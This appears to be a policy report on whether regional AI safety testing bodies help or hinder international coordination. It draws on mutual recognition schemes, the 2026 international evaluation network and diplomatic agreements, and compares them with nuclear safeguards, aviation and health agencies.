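$2.5 million is about 0.005% of sales for a company with yearly sales of $50 billion, but half of sales for a start-up that sells $5 million a year. Separate standards can therefore protect large foreign developers from small local competitors, which is the opposite of what many advocates of AI sovereignty want.

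A lack of standards also hurts small firms, because they need lawyers to interpret a vague law. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, call harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the AI Act. Their study draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, and focuses particularly on start-ups and smaller firms. A small firm is probably best off with one clear standard that many countries accept.

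A common test can miss the same hazard in all five jurisdictions, but the local parts reduce that risk if local experts write new questions for them. For most regions, writing a local part is a better use of scarce experts than writing a complete standard, and it is easier to defend under trade law.

### How mutual recognition works

Jurisdictions that want to keep their own standards can avoid repeated tests through mutual recognition, an agreement to accept each other's test results or certificates as their own. In one form, a tester in Kenya might check a chatbot against Tanzania's standard, so Tanzania only has to trust the tester. In the other, Tanzania might accept a chatbot that meets Kenya's standard, so it has to trust the standard as well. The first form lets countries keep different laws, but companies still have to meet each country's.

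An agreement on AI tests would need roughly these steps:

1. The governments choose a narrow subject, such as resistance to fraud requests in Kiswahili.
2. They compare their standards and decide which results will count as equivalent.
3. Each names the testers it vouches for. The others check them, for instance by giving every tester the same model with a known fault.
4. A tester examines a system and records the exact version, the settings and the detailed results.
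5. The other governments accept the report without a new test, but can still act if the system causes harm.
6. The agreement sets out when a certificate lapses and how a government can suspend a tester.

The second step is harder for AI than for most products. In the Network's exercises, automated judges often disagreed with people, and a faulty test environment could make an agent fail. Two honest testers could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. The Network's shared guidance gives testers a common starting point, but it doesn't certify anyone.

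The last step also matters more for AI models. A toaster stays the same after its test, but a developer can change a model every few weeks. Repeating the full test after every change would remove most of the savings, while a certificate without an end date would soon describe a version no longer in use. A sensible compromise is a short repeat test after each update and a full one after a major change.

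Developers will also look for the easiest tester. If nine testers catch a fault 90% of the time and a tenth catches it half the time, a developer with something to hide will go to the tenth, and all ten jurisdictions will accept the result. Mutual recognition can thus lower the standard of testing in all ten jurisdictions to that of the weakest tester, so the checks on testers in the third step have to continue for as long as the agreement lasts.

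The number of agreements is a further problem. Suppose, as an illustration, that ten jurisdictions want to recognise one another's results in pairs. Each has nine partners, and every agreement covers two jurisdictions:

10 × 9 / 2 = 45 agreements

If ten members each made an agreement with every other member, they would need 45 agreements. One shared scheme would replace all of them. An eleventh member would then only have to join the scheme, instead of making ten new agreements.

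This count leaves out the risk of delay under a single scheme, where all ten governments have to accept the same text and one reluctant government can hold up the rest. Two or three willing neighbours could write the text first and let others join on the same terms. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could begin with the Kiswahili fraud tests that Kenya's institute has already started to write.

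## Does regional building help or hinder international coordination?

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could write a shared test for fraud in Kiswahili and invite other countries to use it. They could also become so attached to it that they refuse to change it when most of the world settles on a different one. Trade economists have argued about a similar question since 1991, when Jagdish Bhagwati asked in *The World Trading System at Risk* whether regional trade agreements were building blocks or stumbling blocks for free trade worldwide.

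The economist Jagdish Bhagwati feared that regional trade agreements were stumbling blocks to worldwide tariff cuts. Members of a regional agreement drop their tariffs on one another's goods but keep those on goods from outside. Companies that profit from this have a reason to lobby against a worldwide cut, and governments busy with regional talks have fewer negotiators left for global ones. Other economists replied that a few neighbours can agree sooner than a hundred governments, and that companies used to regional competition are less afraid of global competition.

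The evidence from trade is mixed. *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization* (Limão, 2006) found that the US cut its general tariffs less on goods it imported duty-free from preferred partners. *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Toward Nonmembers?* (Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas, 2008) found that when any of ten Latin American countries lowered a tariff for its partners, it tended to lower that tariff for outsiders too, except in customs unions, whose members set a common tariff on goods from outside.

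The parallel with AI safety is imperfect. A regional trade agreement is designed to put outsiders at a disadvantage, while a published safety test in Kiswahili does them no harm and may help them. A regional product standard is more like a tariff, because it favours local companies that already meet it. Bhagwati's worry therefore applies more to regional standards than to regional testing.

### The two theses applied to AI safety

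According to the building-block thesis, regional bodies help international coordination by training staff who can join international tests and by collecting language data and incident reports that nobody else has. They can also represent many small states at once and continue technical work while the US and China disagree. Atlantic Council commentary from Geneva proposes a "federated network" of such bodies, comparing it to the internet, where independent networks cooperate through shared technical standards without a central authority. Its African example, Smart Africa's AI council, is weak because the council's six themes do not include safety.

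Under the stumbling-block thesis, regional building poses three dangers. Separate rules can become entrenched because testers and companies that have spent money adopting them will resist a change. New bodies can hire away experts whom the international work also needs. And when several bodies cover the same subject, a government can choose whichever requires the least of it.

Some supporters of regional building accept these dangers. In Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, a scholar at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations calls regional governance a complement to global rules. But the scholar also warns that very strict regional rules could become market barriers, and that one country could dominate the rule-making and squeeze out its neighbours.

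A regional body can save experts' time if its member states stop sending their own specialists to international forums. Suppose ten states each send a specialist to six forums, and each forum takes that person six weeks a year, including preparation. Together they spend 10 × 6 × 6 = 360 weeks. If a single regional delegate attends all six instead, and each state spends one week per forum briefing that delegate, the total falls to 36 + 60 = 96 weeks. But if the states keep sending their own specialists as well, it rises to 456 weeks.

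Whether a region goes on to join a global scheme depends on what it still has to gain. Let V be the value of the global scheme to the region's members, r the part of that value that the regional body already gives them, and c the cost of joining. The region has a reason to join if

V − r > c

Suppose that joining is worth 10 (V) to states with no regional body but costs 12 because they have no trained staff, so they stay out. A regional body then trains staff, which cuts the cost of joining to 4, and runs its own tests, which are worth 3. Joining now adds 7 for a cost of 4, so the states join, and the regional body has been a building block. If its tests were worth 8, joining would add only 2, and the states would stay out. They would also stay out if the tests were worth 3 but were so unusual that converting them raised the cost of joining to 8.

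A region that stays out of international coordination because its own tests are very good has served its people well, and any loss falls mainly on people elsewhere. That loss is small if the tests cover medical advice in a local language, but much larger if they cover misuse that crosses borders.

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to compare centralised and fragmented AI governance. They thought a central organisation would have more political power and avoid duplicated work. But it could also be slow and hard to reform, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They saw some good in forum shopping, where governments choose the most convenient body, because it lets them resume a blocked negotiation elsewhere. They concluded that a badly designed central organisation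 could be worse than fragmentation, and that researchers should watch whether the separate bodies start to organise themselves.

### What the Network's members share

The Network is the best place to look for such self-organisation. Its members compare methods, run joint tests and publish guidance, but have not given it the power to bind them.

After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members listed eight areas of consensus, which appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, report how uncertain the result is, and give enough detail for others to repeat the work. They also agreed that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. Nine of the ten members had earlier tested models in several languages together, and the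 inclusion of this point is modest evidence that local concerns can enter the shared agenda.

The members' July 2026 guidance is more detailed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated tests and recommends these steps, among others:

- Divide the questions into three separate sets. Use two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.
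- Grade every model's answers by the same criteria. The prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best that each model can do.
- Check a representative sample of the automated grades against human judgement.
- Keep complete records of the questions and answers, with the model's version, its provider and all the settings.

If evaluators in Nairobi and Seoul follow the same steps and get different scores, they can compare their records to find out why. One of them may have used a different version of the model or a grader that missed polite refusals.

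Much of the guidance comes from the members' own work. It builds mainly on a draft guide from NIST in the US and recommends two testing tools, Inspect from the UK institute and Moonshot from Singapore. It also refers readers to a Singaporean testing kit and a joint British and American paper on analysing test records. This is good evidence that separate institutes can contribute to a common method, but weaker evidence that regional bodies can, because nearly all these contributions are national and the EU is the Network's only regional member.

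The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, uplift studies or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. It says that many of its practices also apply to AI agents, but refers evaluators elsewhere for the problems specific to testing them. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. A new institute in Dakar could use it to run an existing test well, but would need other help to write a test in Wolof, and possibly nobody else will write one.

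The members also listed five questions on which they had not agreed:

- Should an evaluation start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money, staff and time are short?
- Which methods and results should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them?

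The questions about priorities and whole systems matter most for poorer regions, because their evaluators will be short of nearly everything and many of the harms they worry about come from systems such as welfare programs. In July the members still had not agreed on priorities.

Confidential findings are the clearest limit on cooperation. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers. Suppose a Kenyan team finds a way to make a chatbot write convincing fraud messages. Under the proposal, the developer and governments in the Network could receive the full method, while the public would get only a general description. But the proposal does not require evaluators to share such results. Tanzania is outside the Network, so it would hear of the problem only if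 Kenya or another recipient chose to pass on a warning.

Membership in the Network does not give a country the right to access models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to delay giving new models to the UK institute for testing, even though the US and UK are both members, and the Network offered the UK no remedy.

The members describe the Network's purpose differently. The UK institute describes it as building trust and supporting the adoption of AI. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US agency says its participation should promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Technical work can continue despite that difference, because evaluators can agree on how to report an error margin without sharing each other's political aims. But China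 has never been a member, so the Network's record provides little evidence about whether such work can continue across the deepest political divide.

### Does capacity buy a seat at the table?

Advocates often add that a region without its own experts will have no say when others set the rules. The UK's experience partly supports this. After the UK's institute tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said many other countries were extremely interested in learning from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She planned to work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology that the US and China dominate. However, the UK is also rich, a close US ally and the host of the first AI safety summit, so its influence cannot come from testing alone.

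Kenya is a better test because it has fewer of these advantages. It was a founding member of the Network in November 2024. By then it had done more on AI safety than other African states, at least on paper, but its best-known technical contributions, the Kiswahili grading and the fraud tasks, came after it joined. This order suggests that Kenya needed only a modest start to join, and that membership then gave it a chance to build and show its skill.

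India has a large technology industry but no working institute and no seat, which fits the idea that a government needs an institute to represent it. China has some of the world's most capable AI developers but no seat either, so political trust matters too. The founders may also have wanted at least one African member, in which case a second African applicant could find it harder to join.

A government with a seat in the Network can influence tests, as Kenya did with its fraud tasks, but it has no vote on whether a developer may release a model. A government that cares mostly about release decisions would get less from a seat than advocates suggest.

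A regional organisation could in principle hold one seat in the Network for many states, as the EU does. Kenya has a seat but no mandate to speak for the rest of Africa, so a seat for the African Union would give dozens of governments a route into the joint tests. But some members may also keep their own seats, which could weaken the shared one. France sits in the Network both by itself and through the EU, and if ASEAN got a seat, Singapore would probably want to keep its own. ASEAN states without a national institute would then depend on the regional seat, while Singapore, the most skilled member, would have less reason to put its best people there.

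### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments can also join competing international groupings. In September 2026, The Jakarta Post reported the membership of the two largest rivals, both less than a year old. Pax Silica, which the US leads, works on AI supply chains, including chips and the equipment to make them. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, began in July 2026.

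| Grouping | Leading government | Size | Southeast Asian members | Main purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pax Silica | US | 24 signatories | Singapore, Philippines | Secure supply chains |
| WAICO | China | 37 member states | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Vietnam | Build members' AI capacity |
| The Network | UK (coordinator in 2026) | 10 members | Singapore | Agree on ways to test AI |

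Nine of ASEAN's 11 members have therefore joined one of the rival groupings, and none appears in both. The newspaper's lists include neither Thailand nor Timor-Leste.

The US and China describe US technology partnerships very differently. When Pax Silica began in December 2025, the US State Department said it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries, and denied that it wanted to isolate anyone. In mid-November 2026, the US and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising joint action against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and against "non-market policies" (VOA, 2026), a phrase American officials often use about China. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed dividing countries by ideology and forming closed, exclusive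 groups.

Ali Abdullah Wibisono, who teaches international relations at the University of Indonesia, said at a discussion in Jakarta that Washington wanted to keep unwanted powers away from advanced chips and that Beijing wanted to become technologically self-sufficient. The panel advised Indonesia and ASEAN to proceed cautiously.

So far the groupings are not direct rivals in AI safety. Pax Silica deals with supply chains and infrastructure, and WAICO with capacity building. Neither purpose requires members to use a particular safety test, so a state could join WAICO for training and still follow the Network's guidance. The stumbling-block thesis would be much stronger if either grouping issued its own tests and asked members to reject the other's results.

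Even without rival tests, the split could make it harder to share sensitive findings. Malaysia, which is to host ASEAN AI Safe and plans its own institute, belongs to WAICO. Singapore, which has the region's most experienced institute, signed both Pax Silica's founding declaration and the San Francisco declaration. Six of the Network's ten members, including the US and UK, also signed in San Francisco. If Singapore learned through the Network how to break a model's safeguards, the US might object to it sharing the method with Malaysia. The two institutes could still exchange language tests, which contain few secrets.

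ASEAN may also be more useful because its members are split between the two groupings. They already meet there, and because they decide by consensus, neither side can easily commit the whole organisation to Washington or Beijing. Consensus also lets a single government block any contentious agreement, so a common position is more likely on fraud or on testing in Malay than on chips.

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, has offered a way to avoid choosing between the camps. In June 2026 she cautioned against a narrow view of AI sovereignty, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). She said most countries could not realistically own every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, and should instead make sure they can govern AI well and choose their own partners. She cited SEA-LION, an open language model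 that Singapore developed and trained on Southeast Asian languages, with more than 200,000 downloads.

Her view makes international coordination easier, since a government that wants good choices has reason to use good foreign tests, while one that wants to own everything will see them as another dependency. But Singapore has an interest in promoting this view, because it is small, rich and well connected, and its neighbours would partly depend on Singaporean models and tools.

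Choosing partners also has limits. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though US-headquartered companies are exempt. The rule applies to Singapore even though it is a member of Pax Silica.

### What the global channels did in 2026

The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* argues that superpower rivalry has stalled global rules, while regional blocs such as ASEAN are moving fast enough for rules to take hold. The claim about ASEAN is doubtful, given the delays to its voluntary AI safety network. Governments did agree on several things globally in 2026, though mostly on plans and principles.

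The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Unlike the Network, it is a forum for all UN members. According to the Atlantic Council commentary, participants discussed the practical institutions that AI governance needs and recognised that excluding much of the world threatens AI's future. These were themes of the discussion, not decisions. Political agreement will probably remain slow, according to the commentary, but work on shared reporting and test methods can start without it.

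On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron led an online meeting of about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers. Nine governments and nine companies signed the resulting text. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

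For regions with little testing capacity, the most useful promise is to publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public collection of them. The signatories also recognise the Network's role in making methods and results easier to compare and easier for countries in different regions to use. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Their promise on independent evaluation is much weaker, because they support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice.

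The signatories also promise to work on reporting serious incidents. They want to categorize incidents the same way and speed up warnings between companies and governments. But they agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help, so a government that needs a warning next month cannot rely on the declaration to provide it.

Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacks teeth. The UK wants to continue the work when it chairs the G20 in 2027, which would bring in more of the large economies.

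The list of signatories is another weakness. Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the US did not sign. China and the members of ASEAN did not sign either, and the list of participants had no official representative of the EU, whose AI Office has the strongest legal powers over frontier models. The declaration is open to new signatories, and the number of governments grew from six in that early report to nine in the Dutch one. Kenya is in the Network but did not sign, while Sierra Leone signed without being in it, so a government evidently does not need an institute to take part in this kind of diplomacy.

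The US and China, meanwhile, talked directly, holding their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that they agreed to set up a channel for major AI incidents and to meet again before the end of the year. By mid-November the channel was not yet working, and the two sides still relied mostly on contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

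Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported more generally that Xi told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The two accounts are compatible, but an oral summary by one side is weak evidence of a firm commitment.

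Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would contain or when they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November.

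These talks weaken the claim that regions must act because the great powers will not speak to each other, but they also give regions a new reason to organise. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the two sides would work on sharing ways to test advanced AI. If they agree on tests, every other government may have to accept those tests. An incident channel between two capitals does not protect third countries, either. If a Chinese-made agent broke into a bank in Jakarta, China might warn the United States but have no agreed duty to warn Indonesia.

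### Building a regional body that others can work with

A regional body's founders have considerable control over how hard it is to join a wider scheme, and using compatible tests is the best way to make joining easier. If tests have a common part and a local part, evaluators should report the two scores separately, so that people elsewhere can compare the common scores and still learn from the local ones.

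Sharing questions also makes the results more precise. In the Canadian department's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, so its score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. If another institute gives the same model 100 similar questions and it answers 87 correctly, the difference may be due to chance. With separate samples, each institute would need about 610 questions for a four-point gap to exceed what chance would usually produce. A small institute would struggle to write that many, but five institutes could write 122 each and exchange them.

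Test questions should not all be published, because later models may learn the answers. The Canadian department proposes withholding a large share and suggests that bodies such as the Network's members are well placed to hold it. This conflicts somewhat with the Paris signatories' plan for a public collection, which could include testing tools. A reasonable division would be to publish the methods, the results and a few sample questions, and to exchange the rest privately.

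Rules for sharing findings should specify who receives what and by when. A region might require its evaluators to report a serious weakness to the developer immediately, to member governments within three days, and to the public in summary within 90 days. The exact deadlines matter less than setting them in the founding agreement, because governments are most tempted to withhold a finding when it is valuable.

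A developer may refuse access to an evaluator that must report its findings to ten governments. The reporting duty could therefore apply automatically to models with public weights and to services already open to the public, which the evaluator can test without special permission. For other models, evaluators could negotiate terms with the developer and publish which kinds of findings they have agreed to withhold. Members would then at least know what kinds of findings they might be missing.

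Open membership reduces the danger of a closed bloc. Any state willing to use the common tests could join, including one from another region that shares a language. The Global Times scholar recommends long enough transition periods and access for foreign companies that follow the rules, and these measures would also limit the harm to trade. But openness makes secrets harder to protect, and governments will not send instructions for breaking a model's safeguards to every state that asks, particularly when the members belong to rival groupings.

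Two levels of membership would ease this problem. All members could use the methods, training and public results, while those that met agreed security rules could also receive confidential findings. The poorest states might struggle to meet these rules and so remain in the lower level for years. The regional body could help by paying for secure equipment, or by turning each confidential finding into a warning that every member can act on without seeing the dangerous details.

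Incident contacts are probably the easiest feature to add. The US–China channel illustrates that, besides an agreement between leaders, such a contact needs a named office, a rule for which incidents to report, and a plan for what happens after a report. The Atlantic Council commentary adds that people have to describe failures in the same terms, or nobody can tell whether two reports concern the same problem. A region could adopt the categories that the Paris signatories want to develop. Until those exist, it could agree with its neighbours on a short form covering the model, the harm, the time, and whether the danger continues.

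The office also needs permission to act quickly. If all 11 ASEAN governments had to approve a warning, it could arrive after the attack. Members could authorise the duty officer in advance to forward any warning that meets the agreed rule, and leave questions of blame to their ministers.

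## What do regional bodies in nuclear safeguards, aviation, health and finance show?

Nuclear inspectors, aviation authorities, health agencies and financial regulators have divided work between regional and global bodies for years, in some cases decades. Nuclear safeguards are the closest parallel to testing frontier models, because inspectors examine dangerous technology they don't own and have to convince foreign governments of their findings. The other three fields show how small states pool scarce staff and what happens when two bodies claim the same job.

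### How nuclear inspectors work

Safeguards are checks that a country is not diverting uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies them worldwide. It covered 190 states in 2024 and made more than 3,000 on-site checks, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Two regional systems also carry out inspections alongside the IAEA. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) covers the EU, and the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) covers the two countries that founded it.

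Much of the work is bookkeeping:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should hold 1,050 kg. If inspectors find 1,046 kg, they have to work out whether measurement error could explain the missing 4 kg. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anybody has moved the material.

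### Euratom and the cost of inspecting twice

In the early 1970s, Euratom and the IAEA agreed that both would inspect the Euratom member states that had no nuclear weapons. The agreement required the IAEA to make full use of Euratom's system and avoid unnecessary duplication, as *How Euratom Evaluates Five Years New Partnership Approach IAEA* (1997) recounts.

Euratom and the IAEA duplicated much of each other's work. At some plants IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors work, and at others the two teams inspected together. Thorstensen and Chitumbo estimate in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the two bodies took more than 600 samples for analysis in 1990, though about half as many would have been enough. Each was also developing its own video surveillance system. A joint review in 1991 concluded that the IAEA was using far more inspectors in the EU than it needed and wasting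 its resources.

In 1992 the two bodies replaced these arrangements with the New Partnership Approach. Its main rule was "one job, one person", meaning that an inspector from either body would do the task and quality checks would let the other body rely on the result. Each year an ordinary reactor would get one full stocktake and three shorter inspections, each of which a single inspector from either body could carry out. Euratom could install the cameras, with devices that confirmed where the cameras had been, and staff from both bodies would review the footage together in Luxembourg.

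The table shows the IAEA's inspection effort in person-days per year.

| Where | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First plant making mixed uranium–plutonium fuel | about 650 | 330 |
| Second plant making such fuel | about 410 | 290 (in 1993) |
| German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 |
| All Euratom states without nuclear weapons | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The total fell by 60%, but not all of the drop was due to the new approach. Two large facilities had closed, and the first plant in the table was not fully operating. Some of the saving also came from dropping inspections that went beyond the IAEA's own requirements, which the agency could have done without a partner. Thorstensen and Chitumbo were IAEA officials, so they had a further reason to present the reform favourably. Still, the 86% cut at the German plant is hard to explain unless the earlier effort was excessive. The agreement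 in Europe also freed IAEA staff time, some of which went to the new states of the former Soviet Union.

Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general at the time, limited this cooperation because he thought the IAEA's members would accept a partnership with Euratom but not the delegation of the IAEA's tasks. The IAEA had to get all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions. If it had accepted Euratom's word, governments outside Europe could have complained that Europeans were inspecting themselves.

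### Argentina, Brazil and the agreement of 1991

ABACC grew out of slowly improving relations between two rivals, Argentina and Brazil. They signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. According to NTI, an American non-profit, a Brazilian delegation visited Argentina's uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and an Argentine delegation visited Brazil's plant at Aramar the following year. The two countries created ABACC in July 1991. That December, the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a safeguards agreement, which took effect in March 1994.

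ABACC has Argentine inspectors check Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Each government names two of the four members of its commission. Its secretariat has six Argentine and six Brazilian officials, and the secretary and deputy swap roles every year. In a request to the UN, *Observer status for the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control*, the two countries' ambassadors argue that cross-inspection helps keep the results impartial (Tropepi and Danese, 2025).

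The inspectors work in the nuclear industry at home, and ABACC calls on them for particular missions instead of employing them permanently. In 2024 it had about 100 inspectors on its list and used 55 of them, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). This gives it experienced people without paying 100 full-time salaries, but industry employees end up inspecting the industry. Cross-inspection removes the worst conflict of interest, because nobody inspects their own employer. Inspectors from the two countries could still go easy on each other, which is one reason a separate check by the IAEA is valuable.

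Under the four-party agreement, the process has these steps:

1. Each government reports its nuclear material to ABACC.
2. ABACC checks the reports, inspects the facilities and sends the accounting data to the IAEA.
3. The IAEA verifies ABACC's findings, partly through its own measurements and observations.
4. ABACC and the IAEA each reach a conclusion.
5. If the IAEA finds that a country has broken the agreement, it refers the case to the UN Security Council.

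The safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to take "due account of the technical effectiveness" of the regional system, and requires both the IAEA and ABACC to avoid unnecessary duplication. They therefore carry out many inspections together and share equipment. ABACC owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in Argentina and Brazil in 2024.

ABACC completed its whole plan for 2024, making 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and 61 visits to check the design of facilities. It found no evidence that either country had broken its commitments. ABACC reports on its website that it made 119 inspections in 2025 and hosted the yearly meeting of the four parties in November 2026. These figures are good evidence that a small regional body can keep inspecting for more than 30 years, but weaker evidence that it would detect a violation, since an inspectorate that missed violations would also report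 none. The IAEA's own measurements make the clean record more believable.

A single operation can also quickly strain a small team. Between April and September 2024, ABACC's inspectors had to be present almost continuously while a Brazilian power station moved spent fuel into dry storage. The transfer raised the year's inspection effort by nearly 40% or by 60%; the annual report gives both figures.

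### Two disputes over regional findings

Marco Marzo, ABACC's secretary in 2024, thinks the IAEA still makes too little use of what regional inspectors find. In *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (2025), he calculates that the IAEA devoted about 37% of its 2023 safeguards spending to Euratom and ABACC states. An expert group proposed in 1999 that the IAEA consider regional systems when planning its work and evaluating countries, but Marzo says IAEA staff ignored the proposals. He also complains that the IAEA considers a regional system's effectiveness in its assessments without publishing its criteria for effectiveness.

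His figure does not show how much of the spending is wasteful, because Europe has a large nuclear industry and even an efficient inspectorate would spend a lot there. He also led one of the two bodies that would gain status from the change. But his complaint about missing criteria is fair. Without written criteria, a regional body has no standard to meet, and governments elsewhere have less reason to set one up if they don't know whether that body would reduce the IAEA's inspections.

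The other dispute concerns the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA more power to look for undeclared nuclear sites. According to Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil argues that its mutual inspections with Argentina are a substitute for the protocol. In 2010 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, was negotiating conditions for selling the most sensitive technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), an American think tank, objected to a compromise that exempted Argentina and Brazil, arguing that it would undermine the protocol as a global standard. In 2011 the suppliers group recognised the four-party agreement as an alternative to the protocol.

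The Carnegie Endowment's objection is strong because most of ABACC's work concerns declared material, and counting that material accurately does not reveal a secret plant. Here the regional system has hindered international coordination by giving two governments grounds to refuse a stricter global rule. But the same system helped international coordination earlier. According to Marzo, basing the four-party agreement on the regional system made it easier to approve, and that agreement opened all nuclear activities in both countries to the IAEA. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) also calls ABACC very important for regional confidence while finding limits in the existing arrangements.

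### Aviation: shared inspectors and foreign certificates

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards. Each state must license its pilots, and certify and inspect its airlines. A country with one small airline still needs experts in flying, maintenance and aircraft design, and regional safety oversight organisations let several countries share them. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office supplies inspectors to island states such as Kiribati and Tonga. The East African Community has an agency in Uganda that harmonises its members' rules and helps them share inspectors. The states remain legally responsible even when they use shared inspectors. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has more power and certifies aircraft designs for all EU members.

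ICAO audits each state by asking several hundred questions about its laws, staff and inspections. The main score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. In 2012, African ministers set a goal for every state on the continent to score at least 60% by the end of 2017, but many did not. This shows that pooling inspectors is not enough, but it does not prove that the regional bodies failed, because a visiting inspector cannot pass an aviation law or pay a national authority's staff.

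States have good reasons to take the audits seriously. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, a state has to recognise another's licences and airworthiness certificates if they meet the minimum standards. When ICAO publicly flagged a serious safety concern in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017.

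Recognizing another regulator's approval can also spread its mistakes. Many countries approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but EASA and other authorities relied heavily on the US regulator's certification, and few examined the flight-control system that turned out to be faulty. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after that system pushed their noses down. The authorities had all missed the same fault, as in the example of two evaluators. EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the US did, then carried out its own review and cleared it about two months after the US.

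### Health: two bodies that can declare an emergency

The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, and critics blamed the World Health Organization (WHO) for reacting slowly. African leaders had already discussed creating their own public health agency, and the epidemic made the need urgent. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), an agency of the African Union, opened in January 2017. In 2022 the African Union gave it more autonomy.

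In early February 2020, Senegal and South Africa were the only African countries with laboratories that could test for COVID-19. Africa CDC and WHO trained staff from other countries, and most African states could test within months. The African Union also set up a trust to buy vaccines jointly, which ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson with an option on 180 million more. But fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated by the end of 2021. Africa CDC could train people quickly, while joint buying did little good until manufacturers had doses to deliver.

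Africa CDC and WHO's regional office for Africa have overlapping roles. The WHO office covers 47 countries, while Africa CDC's parent organization, the African Union, has 55 members, including North African states that belong to another WHO region. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify WHO of a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The regulations don't require them to notify Africa CDC, which relies on its own arrangements with governments for the same data.

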